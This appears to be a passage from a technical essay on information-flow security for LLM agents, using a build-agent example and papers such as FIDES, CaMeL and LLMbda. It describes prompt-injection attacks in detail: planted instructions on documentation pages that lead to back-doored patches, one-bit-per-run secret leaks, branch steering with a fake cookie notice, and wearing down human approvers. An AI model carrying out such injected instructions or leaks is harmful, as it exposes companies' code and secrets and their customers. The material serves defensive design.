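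The planner can also still do other trusted work after fetching the pages. For example, if the engineer's request includes changing a version number in the production repository to a stated value, the planner can make that change.

The split protects the planner's label, but it doesn't make the repair any more trusted. Suppose the planner tries to write `#patch` to production. The decision to write and the choice of repository are trusted, but the patch's contents are not, because they came from the quarantined model, which had read the page. If the designer requires trusted contents, the trusted-action check blocks the call. If the designer exempts them, as with the text of a Slack message, the call passes and may deliver a back door to customers.

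It also moves the difficult part of the job to the quarantined model, which has to work out the repair because the planner can see neither the code nor the documentation. CaMeL's idea of using a smaller model for reading makes sense for extracting an email address, but it is poorly suited to working out a repair.

### When the next step depends on what the page says

In the build example, the planner could list its calls without knowing what the page said. Costa and colleagues call such a task *data independent*. More exactly, let *D* be the set of possible states of the data before the task begins, and let *S*(*d*) be the sequences of tool calls and final answers that solve the task when the state is *d*. The task is data independent if at least one sequence works for every state:

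⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over all *d* in *D*.

A task is *data dependent* if the planner has to learn something before it can choose the right calls, and data independent if it doesn't. Forwarding emails is data independent, and so is summarising them, as long as a quarantined model does the reading.

How often the difference matters depends on the kind of work. In AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues classified 5 per cent of the office tasks and 10 per cent of the travel tasks as data dependent, compared with 44 per cent in banking and 43 per cent in Slack. Many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions.

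Their example of a data-dependent task is a request to check the top three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. The planner can't decide whether to call the calendar tool without some information from the emails. FIDES lets it obtain a very small amount:

1. The planner reads the emails, which go into a variable.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request and requires a yes-or-no answer. The software prevents the model from producing anything else.
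3. The planner inspects the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, it asks the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants in a fixed format. These details stay in a variable.
5. It passes that variable to the calendar tool.

A yes-or-no answer gives the planner one fact, and an attacker who controls an email can't fit a new instruction into the word "yes". When a task has more than two possible next steps, the planner can offer a fixed list of options, such as scheduling a meeting, forwarding the email or sending an out-of-office reply. Willison's 2023 proposal already made an exception for such answers, provided the controller checks that the answer is one of the permitted categories.

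FIDES builds the exception into the label. It orders types of output by how much information they can carry, so a yes-or-no answer ranks below a choice from a list, which ranks below free text. Each value has a security label and a type, and a join takes the higher of each. An answer based on a public email might be labelled ((untrusted, public), yes/no). The designer can allow values with that label to influence the calendar tool but refuse values labelled ((untrusted, public), text).

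This is an endorsement, since untrusted data influences a trusted action. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the calendar call breaks the strict rule and propose a looser one for it. They left typed answers out of their evaluation because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them, so their results give little evidence of how well the method works. Garby and colleagues object that when a system lets a small value through, nobody can tell from that run whether it was the harmless exception the designer intended or a real leak.

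A yes-or-no answer can also do a lot of damage. If the planner asks whether the library's maintainers have approved a release, and a "yes" triggers deployment, an attacker needs only one false answer. The type limits how much an attacker can say, but the designer decides what each answer will cause, so every option on a list has to be acceptable even if an attacker chooses it. For the build agent, even a seemingly safe option like "use the older version of the library" is unacceptable if that version has a known security flaw.

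Foerster and colleagues call this kind of attack *branch steering*. Their planner writes a program full of yes-or-no questions about the screen, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and a separate model answers them. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The program contains a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent is still following its plan when it clicks on the advertisement and ends up on the attacker's site.

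A policy on clicks would not help much, because the same click can close a window or open a malicious page, depending on what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues tried two defences, comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model to confirm what the first had found. They also built attacks on both, one using hidden changes to the page's code and the other using altered pixels.

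For some tasks, no list of options can cover every action that might be needed. Costa and colleagues mention a request to complete everything due today in a to-do app, where the entries determine the actions. Similarly, a library's documentation could require a sequence of commands that the planner had no basis for predicting. The planner must then either read the text and lose its trusted label or leave the task to someone else.

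Even the main run of the build agent has a small dependence of this kind. Once the patch is written, the planner's next step depends on whether the build now passes. The test result depends on the patch, so it is untrusted and secret, and the software hides it from the planner. A yes-or-no answer would let the planner decide whether to request another attempt, but it would also make the planner's context secret unless the designer declassifies the answer. A secret context would block further requests for documentation.

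### What still reaches the user

Text from a quarantined model can mislead the user even if it never reaches the planner. Willison imagines a summary that contains the user's private data in scrambled form and invites the user to paste the scrambled text into a website to see a funny picture. The user would then send the data out without any tool call. Willison doubts AI filters, but he thinks a model that warns users about such requests might be worthwhile.

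SPA treats the user's screen as a destination with its own label and replaces any forbidden item with a mark showing that something is missing. A designer could use this to keep untrusted text off the screen, but then the user could not read a summary of a web page.

The build agent faces this problem at the repair branch. The engineer who reviews the patch will probably first read a short explanation of it, which the quarantined model writes after reading the same documentation page. An attacker who can get a back door into the patch may also be able to make the model describe the patch as a routine fix, so the engineer has to judge the code itself.

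## Allowing exceptions: releasing secrets and relying on outside data

The build agent has left its patch on a repair branch with the label (untrusted, secret), and the build stays broken until somebody moves the patch to production. That move breaks Biba's rules, so it needs an *endorsement*, a deliberate raising of an integrity label. Other jobs need a *declassification*, a deliberate lowering of a confidentiality label. For example, if the library is at fault, the company may want to show the library's maintainers a few lines of private code. For each exception, the designer has to decide what may pass and who can authorise it.

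### Exempt programs in the older models

Systems built on Bell-LaPadula exempted whole programs from the ban on writing down. Once someone had vetted a program whose job was to lower labels, the operating system let it write to lower confidentiality levels. The model doesn't limit what such a program can release, so confidentiality depends on the vetting.

David Clark and David Wilson's 1987 model of commercial data integrity is based on procedures instead of labels. Only certified procedures may change important data, and a procedure that accepts unchecked input must either turn it into valid data or reject it. The model also requires separation of duties, which divides a sensitive job among several people to prevent fraud. Karger and colleagues object that the model provides no way to decide which procedures to certify, and they make the same complaint about Biba's integrity levels.

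Their own model, which they developed for smart cards that run downloaded code, limits how far each exemption goes. A program gets four labels instead of two:

| | Limit on reading | Limit on writing |
|---|---|---|
| **Confidentiality** | the most secret data it may read | the least secret place it may write to |
| **Integrity** | the least trusted data it may read | the most trusted place it may write to |

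For an ordinary program, the two labels in each row are the same, so the usual Bell-LaPadula and Biba rules apply. A program built to clean up unreliable input has different labels in the integrity row, so it may read untrusted data and write trusted data. A program built to release secrets has different labels in the confidentiality row. An independent laboratory evaluates the program, and a certifying body signs the code together with its four labels. The operating system reads the labels when it starts the program.

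Karger and colleagues give the example of an airline's loyalty card. When a car-rental company adds points to the card, a vetted program changes the rental company's confidentiality mark to the airline's before the points reach the customer's account. The program may convert only that partner's mark, and it may not apply any other partner's mark.

The model also allows a program to declassify data only if the program's integrity level is high enough. Karger and colleagues based the details of this rule on a scale from the US Department of Defense. The wider the gap between the most secret data on a system and its least cleared user, the more thorough the evaluation had to be. A system with Secret data and uncleared users needed level B3, one of the highest American evaluation levels at the time. If the data was Top Secret and the users were uncleared, no level on the scale was sufficient.

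A less trusted program may start one of these vetted programs if the vetted program is cleared to read input at the caller's level of trust. Strict Biba would forbid this. The certificate sets the new program's labels, so the caller can't choose them. In an AI agent, an untrusted planner could therefore pass a value to a vetted checker without gaining any of the checker's rights.

### Whether a language model can be the exempt program

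Karger and colleagues treat reading and running as separate permissions. A vetted program may read untrusted data, but it may not run code less trusted than itself. This separation is weaker for a language model, which may follow instructions in the text it is judging, so permission to read a hostile page is close to permission to run it. Letting the model read untrusted data would also require assuming, as Biba's ring policy does, that the reader handles any input correctly, and nobody can currently verify that for a language model.

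A short validator with fixed rules is a much better candidate. Suppose the documentation page recommends a version of the library. The validator accepts the recommendation only if it is three numbers separated by full stops and appears on the company's list of approved versions. An evaluator can read the whole validator, list every output it could produce and decide whether each is acceptable. A hostile page can influence only which approved version the agent uses. Checking the format alone would be far weaker, since a version with a known security flaw has the same format as a safe one.

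A language model can still find the value on the page, as long as the exemption applies to the validator. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), the newer version of the LLMbda calculus paper, illustrates this with an agent that answers email. A quarantined model assigns each message to a category, and ordinary code maps the answer to a fixed set of tags before endorsing it. An attacker who controls the message can choose among *n* tags, which gives at most log₂ *n* bits of influence, or three bits for eight tags.

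The `endorse` operation changes only the integrity half of the label, so a secret value stays secret. It also accounts for what led the program to endorse the value, so if an untrusted page determined whether the operation ran, the result is still untrusted.

No comparable validator exists for a patch, because a well-hidden back door can pass every automated check. The company must therefore either have a person judge the patch or validate the outside data at an earlier point, where it is simple enough to check.

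### Keeping attackers out of the decision to release

Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*, introduced a condition on releasing secrets in systems that an attacker can influence. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, explain it with a very small program:

`if x then y := declassify(z)`

Here *z* is secret, and anyone can read *y*. *x* determines whether the program releases anything, and *z* determines what it releases. An attacker who can change *x* decides whether the release happens, and one who can copy some other secret into *z* can make the program release the wrong one. The declassification is *robust* if the attacker can do neither, which means that an attacker who interferes with the system learns no more than one who only watches it. The designer can then examine what the program releases when nobody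 is attacking it, without considering every possible attack.

Robustness concerns who controls a release and places no limit on its size. A program that publishes a whole customer database on a trusted instruction is still robust. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, therefore separate four questions: what a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. To show why answering one is not enough, they describe a policy that lets a shop log four digits of a customer's credit card number at each purchase. The policy limits what the shop releases but not who picks the digits. An attacker who can choose different digits each time can collect a 16-digit number in four purchases.

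The build agent can leak in the same way if the designer declassifies the yes-or-no result of each build. A hostile documentation page could lead the quarantined model to write a patch that passes only if the first bit of a password in the private code is 1. If the planner fetches another page whenever the build fails, anyone who can read the documentation server's log learns that bit. The next attempt can test the second bit, because the designer limited each release to one bit but let the attacker who controls the page choose what that bit reveals.

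A trusted decision to declassify doesn't prevent this. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization*, a 2021 paper on a programming language for such rules, notes that a program may declassify a secret that an attacker has influenced, even when the attacker has no influence on the decision. The attacker can then affect how much the program reveals.

### Keeping secrets out of what outsiders supply

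Endorsement has a matching weakness. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, describe it with a sealed-bid auction between Alice and Bob:

1. Alice sends her bid to an auctioneer whom both of them trust. The label on the bid prevents anyone from opening it unless both bidders agree.
2. The auctioneer endorses Alice's bid, so she can't change it alone, and sends the sealed bid to both bidders.
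3. Bob can't read the bid, but he can use it in a calculation. He submits a sealed bid defined as Alice's bid plus one.
4. The auctioneer endorses Bob's bid and then opens both.

Bob always wins, and by the smallest possible amount. The auctioneer follows the rule of robust declassification, because both bids are trusted by the time the auctioneer opens them. The error comes earlier, when Bob's bid is endorsed. An honest bid from Bob could not depend on information he wasn't allowed to see.

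Cecchetti and colleagues' condition, *transparent endorsement*, forbids endorsing data that its supplier could not have read. It also catches a flaw in a password checker that endorses a visitor's guess, compares it with the stored password and announces the result. If faulty code passes in the stored password as the guess, a visitor who doesn't know the password gets in. The condition blocks this endorsement because the stored password is labeled as secret from the visitor, which a real guess would not be.

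A system that enforces both conditions has *nonmalleable information flow*. The name comes from cryptography, where an attacker can turn a malleable encrypted message into a related one without reading it. In the four-label lattice, the two conditions work out as follows:

| Label of the data | Declassify it? | Endorse it? |
|---|---|---|
| (trusted, secret) | Yes, if only trusted data influenced the decision. | It is already trusted. |
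| (untrusted, public) | It is already public. | Yes, if no secret influenced the decision. |
| (untrusted, secret) | No. An outsider may have chosen which secret it contains. | No. It may contain secrets that the outsider never saw. |

These exceptions make confidentiality and integrity depend on each other. The system needs a correct integrity label to decide whether it may release a secret, and a correct confidentiality label to decide whether it may trust outside data. A design that tracks only one kind of label can't make either check. A mistake in one label can also break the other property. For example, if a developer forgets to mark a web page as untrusted, whoever controls the page can influence a declassification and obtain a secret.

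Garby and colleagues prove that endorsements alone can't leak secrets in their language, apart from what a program reveals by failing to finish. This is consistent with the auction example, where the harm comes from an endorsement followed by a declassification. A company that uses both needs the stronger conditions.

### Endorsing before the data mixes with secrets

The patch on the repair branch has the label in the last row of the table, so nonmalleable flow allows no exception for it. Without this restriction, the author of a hostile page could get the company to publish a secret that the author has no access to. For example, the page might get the quarantined model to copy an internal password from the private code into an error message. If the company then endorsed the patch, the message would become trusted code, and the next release would show it to customers.

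The company can avoid this by making the exception earlier, when the outside data is still public. Suppose the build fails because the library has renamed a function, and the engineer's request names the old function:

1. A quarantined model reads only the documentation page and returns the new function name. The answer is (untrusted, public).
2. A validator checks that the function exists in the copy of the library that the company has approved, then endorses the name. It is now (trusted, public).
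3. Another model, with an empty context, reads the name and the private code and writes the patch. The patch is (trusted, secret).
4. The agent saves the patch to the production repository, which has the same label.

Both the trusted-action check and the permitted-flow check pass, and the only exception is endorsing one function name. An attacker could still make the model choose the wrong function from the approved library, so the tests and a review are still useful. But the attacker can no longer use the page to add their own back door or to instruct a model that has read the private code what to copy.

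This works only if the useful part of the page fits into a value that a validator can check. If the repair depends on free-form explanation, the model has to read the explanation and the code together, and the patch is labeled (untrusted, secret) again. The first model must also work without details from the private code, because a question that includes them would make the answer secret.

### The two checks, alone and together

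A designer could try to reduce exceptions by enforcing only one of the two checks. Costa and colleagues compare the options, and the table below applies their comparison to the build agent. In the rows where the engineer gives the instruction, the agent has not yet read any outside page.

| Proposed call | Permitted-flow check only | Trusted-action check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planted instruction leads the agent to put private code in a web address. | blocked | blocked, if web requests count as consequential | blocked |
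| A planted instruction leads the agent to put a back door in production. | allowed | blocked | blocked |
| The engineer tells the agent to quote private code in a public bug report. | blocked | allowed | blocked |
| The engineer tells the agent to correct a spelling mistake in production. | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| The agent tries to save an honest repair based on the page to production. | allowed | blocked | blocked |

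Used alone, the permitted-flow check limits what the agent can leak, but a web page can still steer the agent. For example, if a page gets the agent to add a back door to a patch, the patch passes the check because the company's staff are allowed to read everything in it.

With only the trusted-action check, the engineer can release private code by asking for it. Costa and colleagues regard this as a form of robust declassification. Any release happens in a trusted context, so they argue the designer can assume it was intentional. The argument holds for instructions from web pages, but a trusted context doesn't guarantee that anyone intended the release. Okta's test agent gave away its passwords with no attacker in its context, and in Anthropic's internal exercise the harmful instruction came from the user. Costa and colleagues also say that models can misread a user's intentions even when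 all the data is trusted.

The trusted-action check also protects secrets only if the designer classifies every call that sends data out as consequential. Designers can easily overlook web requests because most of them only fetch data, and the check then allows the call in the first row. But classifying web requests as consequential stops the agent from fetching a second page after it reads the first, even if it hasn't yet seen a secret.

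Using both checks blocks every harmful call in the table, but it also blocks two useful ones, the honest repair and the bug report. Using both is still the better starting point, because the designer can add a narrow exception for each useful call. Dropping a whole check to permit the bug report would also permit every other release that a trusted instruction could cause.

### What human approval can authorise

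A person who approves a blocked call acts as an exempt subject. The call can't be judged by its labels, so the software relies on the person's judgement. An engineer may notice that a patch does something odd, which a validator might miss. But the engineer sees only what the approval request shows, and a hostile page can influence much of that.

The page may have influenced the patch, the model's explanation of it, and the timing of the approval request. It could lead the model to reformat 40 files so that one harmful line is hard to find, or to make a series of harmless requests first so that the engineer gets used to approving them. The request might also repeat a false claim that the user has already agreed, like the one in Microsoft's planted bug report.

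The code around the model should therefore write the request, using the labels and the actual call. It needs to show:

- the exact change or message, with any hidden characters made visible, instead of the model's summary;
- the destination and everyone who can see what arrives there;
- the source that made the context untrusted and any secret sources that contributed to the data;
- the check that failed;
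- how long the approval lasts and what else it would permit.

The approval should apply only to the content on the screen. If the patch changes afterwards, the agent has to ask again.

It also matters who approves an exception. In Microsoft's example, Alex's agent wants to send Marco sales figures that came from Priya. Alex can confirm whether he meant to send the message, but Priya is the one who can decide whether Marco may see the figures. For an endorsement, separation of duties suggests a reviewer other than the engineer who requested the repair, because that engineer wants the build to work and so has a reason to accept the first patch that fixes it.

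Nonmalleable flow would not allow anyone to endorse the patch on the repair branch. A company that lets a reviewer endorse it anyway is relying on the reviewer to look for both code that an attacker would want in production and private information that has moved where customers could see it.

Costa and colleagues warn that frequent approval requests can lead to confirmation fatigue, in which people approve out of habit, and that attackers can use social engineering to win approval. Repeated attempts can also get past a careful reviewer. If a reviewer catches 95 per cent of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64 per cent chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). Human approval works best for a few important calls, with validators or narrower permissions handling the rest.

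A designer can also get permission before the agent reads anything from outside. In Garby and colleagues' test agent, the model writes a program from the user's request and includes any endorsements in it. The model first tests the program in a simulated environment, so that errors caused by real outside data can't influence the final version. A hostile page can't add an endorsement later, but it can still supply the value that the program has already endorsed. In their example, the user asks the agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50. If somebody has altered the website, the money goes to the wrong account. A person who approves the payment just before it is sent can at least see the account number, though by then the page has influenced what they're being asked to approve.

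Pre-written endorsements may have made the agent more useful in its test, but the evidence is weak. The agent attempted 16 banking tasks three times each. Using the model Qwen3.7-plus, it completed 36 of 48 attempts with endorsements and 30 without. Using MiMo-v2.5, it completed 31 with endorsements and 26 without. The margins of error were 20 percentage points or more, so chance could explain both differences. No attack succeeded against either model, with or without endorsements.

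### A procedure for granting one exception

The steps below use Sabelfeld and Sands' four questions and the conditions for nonmalleable flow. The example is the renamed library function.

1. **Name the forbidden flow.** Write down the source, the destination, both labels and the check that fails. Here, data from the documentation page has to influence the production repository, and the trusted-action check blocks it.
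2. **Look for a way to avoid it.** Remove the operation, use a credential broker or split the agent, if any of these would do. In this case none of them is enough, because the repair depends on what the page says.
3. **Decide what may pass.** Choose the smallest value that lets the agent finish the task. The agent needs one function name, not the whole page or a complete patch.
4. **Check the value's label.** If it is (untrusted, secret), move the exception to a point before the outside data and the secret meet. The model that reads the page must therefore not see the private code.
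5. **Decide who may authorise it.** For a declassification, only trusted data may influence the decision, and the owner of the secret should agree to it. For an endorsement, the decision must not depend on a secret. The engineer who maintains the build can approve the rule for function names in advance.
6. **Choose what will check it.** Use a fixed validator if one can decide the question, and a person if it can't. A language model may extract the value, but its opinion that the value is safe should not be enough.
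7. **Decide where it happens.** Put the exception at one point in the code and limit the result to one purpose, as with Santos-Grueiro's typed releases. The agent may use the endorsed name to edit a function call and for nothing else.
8. **Decide when it applies and how often.** Tie the permission to one task and limit the number of attempts. A limit matters most for declassification, where many small answers can add up to a whole secret.
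9. **Assume that an attacker chooses the value.** Go through the worst choices that the validator would accept. If one function in the approved library deletes customer data, take it off the list or send that choice to a reviewer.
10. **Test the exception with both checks still on.** Try a planted instruction that asks for a different function, a different destination and a second use. If any of these succeeds, the exception is wider than the one the engineer approved, and the designer has to return to step 3.

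## What the formal guarantees cover and what can still leak

Testing an exception with planted instructions shows whether those particular attacks fail. A proof can cover every attack of a certain kind, including attacks nobody has thought of, but it applies to a mathematical description of the agent. It lets a designer claim that a particular kind of leak can't happen if the labels are correct, every tool call passes through the checks, and outsiders can observe only what the description includes. Two agents can both have security proofs and still prevent different leaks.

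### Two meanings of "no leak"

*Non-interference*, an idea that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer set out in 1982, means that changing the secret changes nothing an outsider sees. This program satisfies it:

```
s := read(secret)
fetch(page A)
```

The program fetches the same page whatever the secret is, so the owner of the web server learns nothing about it.

*Explicit secrecy* is weaker. The program never copies a secret out directly, but its choice of action may depend on one:

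```
s := read(secret)
if s = 1 then fetch(page A) else fetch(page B)
```

Neither request contains any part of the secret, so the program satisfies explicit secrecy. It fails non-interference, because the server's owner can see which page the program fetched and work out whether *s* is 1. A program that put *s* in the web address would fail both properties.

More exactly, let *d* be all the data the agent's tools can reach. Two states of that data look the same to an outsider, written *d*₁ =ₗ *d*₂, if they agree on everything public. Whenever that is so, the two properties require:

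- **Non-interference:** run(*d*₁) =ₗ run(*d*₂), where run(*d*) is the state the agent leaves behind after starting from *d*.
- **Explicit secrecy:** *g*(*d*₁) =ₗ *g*(*d*₂), where *g* is the combined effect of the steps the agent took in one particular run.

Non-interference compares what the agent would do in each state, including any switch to different steps, while explicit secrecy applies the same steps to both states. Each path of the second program satisfies explicit secrecy on its own, because fetching page A has the same public effect whatever the secret is, and so does fetching page B.

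### Why FIDES settles for the weaker property

Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy for planners that track labels, including FIDES. The permitted-flow check covers only the data in a call's arguments. A FIDES planner that has read a secret test result may therefore request either of two public web addresses stored in variables, even if the result determined its choice. Strict Bell-LaPadula would refuse both requests because the planner has read a secret.

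Costa and colleagues accept that someone who sees the sequence of tool calls may learn a limited amount from it. They consider non-interference too restrictive because, they say, it would essentially forbid tools from writing to public places once any tool had read a secret. They note that other systems have made the same compromise, including web browsers and TaintDroid, which tracked private data on smartphones.

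They seem to overstate the restriction for an agent that keeps secrets in variables. If the build agent's planner never sees the private code, and nothing about the code affects its next step, the agent can request another documentation page without violating non-interference, like the first program above. The restriction applies once the planner has looked at the secret or reacted to a result that depends on it.

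The proof also assumes a deterministic model, but models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose an agent fetches either page A or page B, and picks A 60 per cent of the time when a secret bit is 1 and 40 per cent of the time when it is 0. One request doesn't prove which value the bit has, but an outsider who watches many runs can work it out. To cover this leak, a definition has to compare probabilities instead of single outcomes.

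### The objection from the LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues object that explicit secrecy is weakest where a program can turn data into actions and actions back into data, because the program can then leak data efficiently through its choices. An agent that writes and runs code can loop over the bits of a secret and make one choice for each, without consulting the model again. Every execution path satisfies explicit secrecy, yet a single run can reveal the whole secret. The objection is strongest for agents that run generated programs, such as CaMeL. FIDES makes one tool call at a time, so the same leak would be slower and easier to limit.

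Their programming language, LLMbda, therefore tracks the labels of decisions as well as data. Anything the program produces after a decision based on a secret is also secret. They prove *termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference*, which guarantees that, even when the model's output is random, a secret can affect what an outsider sees only by affecting whether the program finishes.

The next table shows two programs that can give an outsider answer A, answer B or no answer.

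| Program | Secret | Answer A | Answer B | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| First | 1 | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Second | 0 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Second | 1 | 40% | 60% | 0% |

The first program satisfies the property, because the two rows could become identical if more of the runs finished. The second doesn't. In symbols, let μ and ν be the probabilities of the visible answers for two values of the secret. The property requires a third set of probabilities, ω, such that

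μ ≤ ω, ν ≤ ω and Σω ≤ 1.

For the first program, ω can give A 80 per cent and B nothing. For the second, ω would have to give A and B at least 60 per cent each, which is impossible because the total would be at least 120 per cent. If a program always finishes, μ and ν must be identical. If it sometimes doesn't, the difference between them, measured as ½Σ|μ − ν|, can't exceed the average probability of getting no answer.

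### What the stronger property costs

LLMbda has to stop some programs partway through. For example, if a program adds a message to a public conversation with the model only when a secret is true, LLMbda stops the program when it tries to add the message. Marking the conversation as secret instead could still leak the secret. When the secret is false, the program adds nothing and the conversation stays public, so an outsider could tell from the model's next answer that the message was missing.

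Stopping the program can reveal up to one bit, since an outsider may notice that no answer arrived, but the program can't then leak another. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's interpreter lacks the check that would stop the program, and that a program can repeat the resulting one-bit leak freely.

For the same reason, a program can't safely catch the error and try something else. An agent may therefore lose a task it has nearly finished. In Garby and colleagues' test agent, the practice run on simulated data does not raise information-flow errors, so they appear only when the agent handles real data.

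Some tasks also conflict with the integrity half of the guarantee. In three of the 16 banking tasks tested, the agent must read an untrusted file and then take an action that requires trusted data. It can't do this without an endorsement, which is an exception to the theorem's integrity guarantee.

### How much a series of choices can reveal

Explicit secrecy does not limit what an agent reveals through its choices, but a designer can bound this leak by counting the choices. If an outsider sees which of two calls the agent makes, each choice reveals at most one bit, averaged over the possible secrets. There are at most 2ᵏ sequences of *k* such choices, so together they reveal at most *k* bits.

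Suppose a deployment token consists of 40 random hexadecimal characters, so it has 16⁴⁰ = 2¹⁶⁰ possible values, or 160 bits. Ten binary choices leave at least 150 of those bits unknown on average. An attacker's chance of guessing the token on the first try rises from 1 in 2¹⁶⁰ to at most 1 in 2¹⁵⁰, which is still negligible.

A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, or about 13.3 bits. Ten binary choices can narrow these to about ten candidates, and fourteen can identify the code, because 2¹⁴ (16,384) is more than 10,000.

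| Secret | Size | What ten two-way choices can leave unknown | Choices that can reveal everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a customer has complained | 1 bit | nothing | 1 |
| A four-digit code | about 13.3 bits | about ten candidates | 14 |
| A random 40-character token | 160 bits | about 2¹⁵⁰ candidates | 160 |

A cap on choices therefore protects long random credentials but not short facts. This makes it less useful for an agent that already uses a credential broker, because the secrets the model still has to read often contain short facts that matter on their own. The designer has to either keep those secrets from influencing any public action or decide that the company can accept the leak.

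The cap also has to count the bits each choice can reveal, which depend on the number of options. If the agent can choose among 1,024 pages, one request can reveal ten bits. If it can fetch page A, page B or neither, each choice can reveal log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The cap should cover the whole time the secret stays in use, since a cap of ten bits per session would allow a 160-bit token to leak in full over 16 sessions. Robust declassification can stop an attacker from choosing which bits the agent releases, but it doesn't limit how many bits the agent releases.

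*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests adding this kind of measurement to the labels, so each output carries an estimate of how much information it contains about each labelled source. This could allow useful work that an all-or-nothing label blocks. But the paper presents it as a research direction, and tracking labels precisely through a language model is still an open problem. Counting the available choices is cruder, but the limit it gives doesn't depend on understanding what happens inside the model.

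### One bit is enough to choose an action

For integrity, non-interference means that changing untrusted data changes nothing that has a trusted label. Typed answers create a small exception. When a FIDES planner acts on a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted page, Costa and colleagues count the page's influence as one bit.

A one-bit answer from an untrusted source can decide whether the agent releases software to customers, even though leaking one bit of a 160-bit token would barely help a thief. If an untrusted answer selects between two actions, both actions must therefore be acceptable.

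The designer also has to consider every combination of untrusted answers, and four yes-or-no answers allow up to 16. Suppose one answer decides whether to skip a slow test, and another decides whether to release the code once the remaining tests pass. The company might accept either action alone but not both together.

Garby and colleagues have not yet formally proved that endorsing a value from a fixed list of *n* limits an attacker's influence to log₂ *n* bits. They also describe a way to stop an attacker from gaining more influence through a series of endorsements, each leading to the next. The system permanently marks each endorsed value and blocks any further endorsement of that value or anything derived from it.

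A list doesn't help with values like the account number on a bill, because the agent can't know in advance which numbers are valid. Garby and colleagues argue that a user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file has chosen to trust that file. The endorsement records that decision, but the proof can't establish that the account is correct.

A trusted decision can also be wrong without any attack. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions because they were untrusted. The planner judged a large payment suspicious from its amount and changed the password without reading the description. The call broke no rule because no untrusted data had influenced it.

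### Timing and message size

Costa and colleagues leave timing and the length of network messages out of their model, although both can depend on a secret. An agent may take longer to process a large private file than a small one, and encryption hides a message's contents but not its approximate size. An outsider who can measure timing or message length may learn more than one bit from a choice between two calls.

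A company can reduce these leaks by sending messages of a standard size at regular intervals, though this slows communication and adds traffic. Costa and colleagues also assume that attackers can't directly observe what passes between the agent and the language model, so a company that uses a hosted model has to protect that connection separately.

### Wrong labels and faulty code

A proof assumes that the initial labels are correct. If a default setting wrongly marks web pages as trusted, the software will work as designed and still treat their content as trusted when it reaches the production repository.

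FIDES also needs a complete description of what each tool may read and write. If a tool saves part of a secret file in a log, but its description doesn't mention the log, the log keeps its old public label. A later call can then send the log to an outsider and pass every check. Garby and colleagues avoid part of this problem in their proof by assuming that all data sources are inside the program. They acknowledge that a more realistic model would include external tools and data.

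Costa and colleagues mention that a system could relabel a document as trusted after a prompt-injection detector approves it, and they warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. The theorem would still hold for the new label, but if an attacker fooled the detector, the system would treat the attacker's instructions as trusted.

The software that enforces the rules can also differ from the version in the proof. In the planning loop that Costa and colleagues analyse, a forbidden call ends the run. In their experiments, the software blocks the call but tells the planner, which can then try something else. This change probably doesn't affect explicit secrecy, which doesn't cover leaks through the choice of action, but it could affect non-interference. A designer who makes a similar change has to check whether the proof still applies.

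Small programming errors can have the same effect as a wrong label. In one flaw that Garby and colleagues describe, inserting an untrusted value into a piece of text implicitly makes the result trusted. They checked their proofs by computer and verified the interpreter that runs their examples. This protects well against mistakes in the tracking rules, but the tool developer still has to label the sources correctly and put a check in front of every sensitive action.

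### False text shown to the user

In their tests, Costa and colleagues count misleading text in an agent's answer as a successful attack only if it alters the planner's actions or violates confidentiality. This fits what they set out to prove, but it leaves the user unprotected against other misleading text.

For example, a hostile documentation page could lead the build agent to report that the library's new version requires turning off a security check. The agent might lack permission to change that setting, and its own calls could all be safe. But if the engineer believes the report and turns off the check by hand, the page has influenced a trusted system through a person. The software can label the report as untrusted and show which page it came from, but the engineer still has to verify the claim before acting on it.

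## Measured security and lost usefulness

A security proof doesn't show how much useful work an agent can still do under the rules, or whether the finished software follows the design. Tests can measure how much useful work the agent does and find some of the places where the software departs from the design. They have to score attacks and honest tasks together, because an agent that refuses everything is perfectly secure but does no useful work.

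### What AgentDojo measures

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and other researchers released in 2024, gives an agent simulated tools in four environments: office work (called "workspace"), travel, banking and Slack. A *user task* is a legitimate request, such as making a reservation or a payment. An *injection task* is an attacker's goal, planted as an instruction in data the agent will read. After each run, ordinary code checks whether the agent completed the user task and whether it completed the injection task.

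The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes, and researchers usually report it both with and without an attack.

A low attack success rate can mean that the agent does very little. One version of the system in *SPA* hides the descriptions of the installed tools from the planner, and about three quarters of its runs failed before any tool ran. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 14.1 per cent of the user tasks, even without label checks.

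The automatic checks can also understate security and overstate usefulness. Costa and colleagues found that AgentDojo sometimes counted an attack as successful when the software had blocked the harmful call. It also credited a planner that could never see untrusted data with completing some tasks that depended on such data, either because the planner had guessed correctly or because the task required no action. A designer should therefore read a sample of the runs behind any score.

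### The FIDES experiment

Costa and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and published their results in 2025. They used 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks, pairing each user task with every injection task from the same environment. Their attacker knew which tools the agent had and planted instructions for using them.

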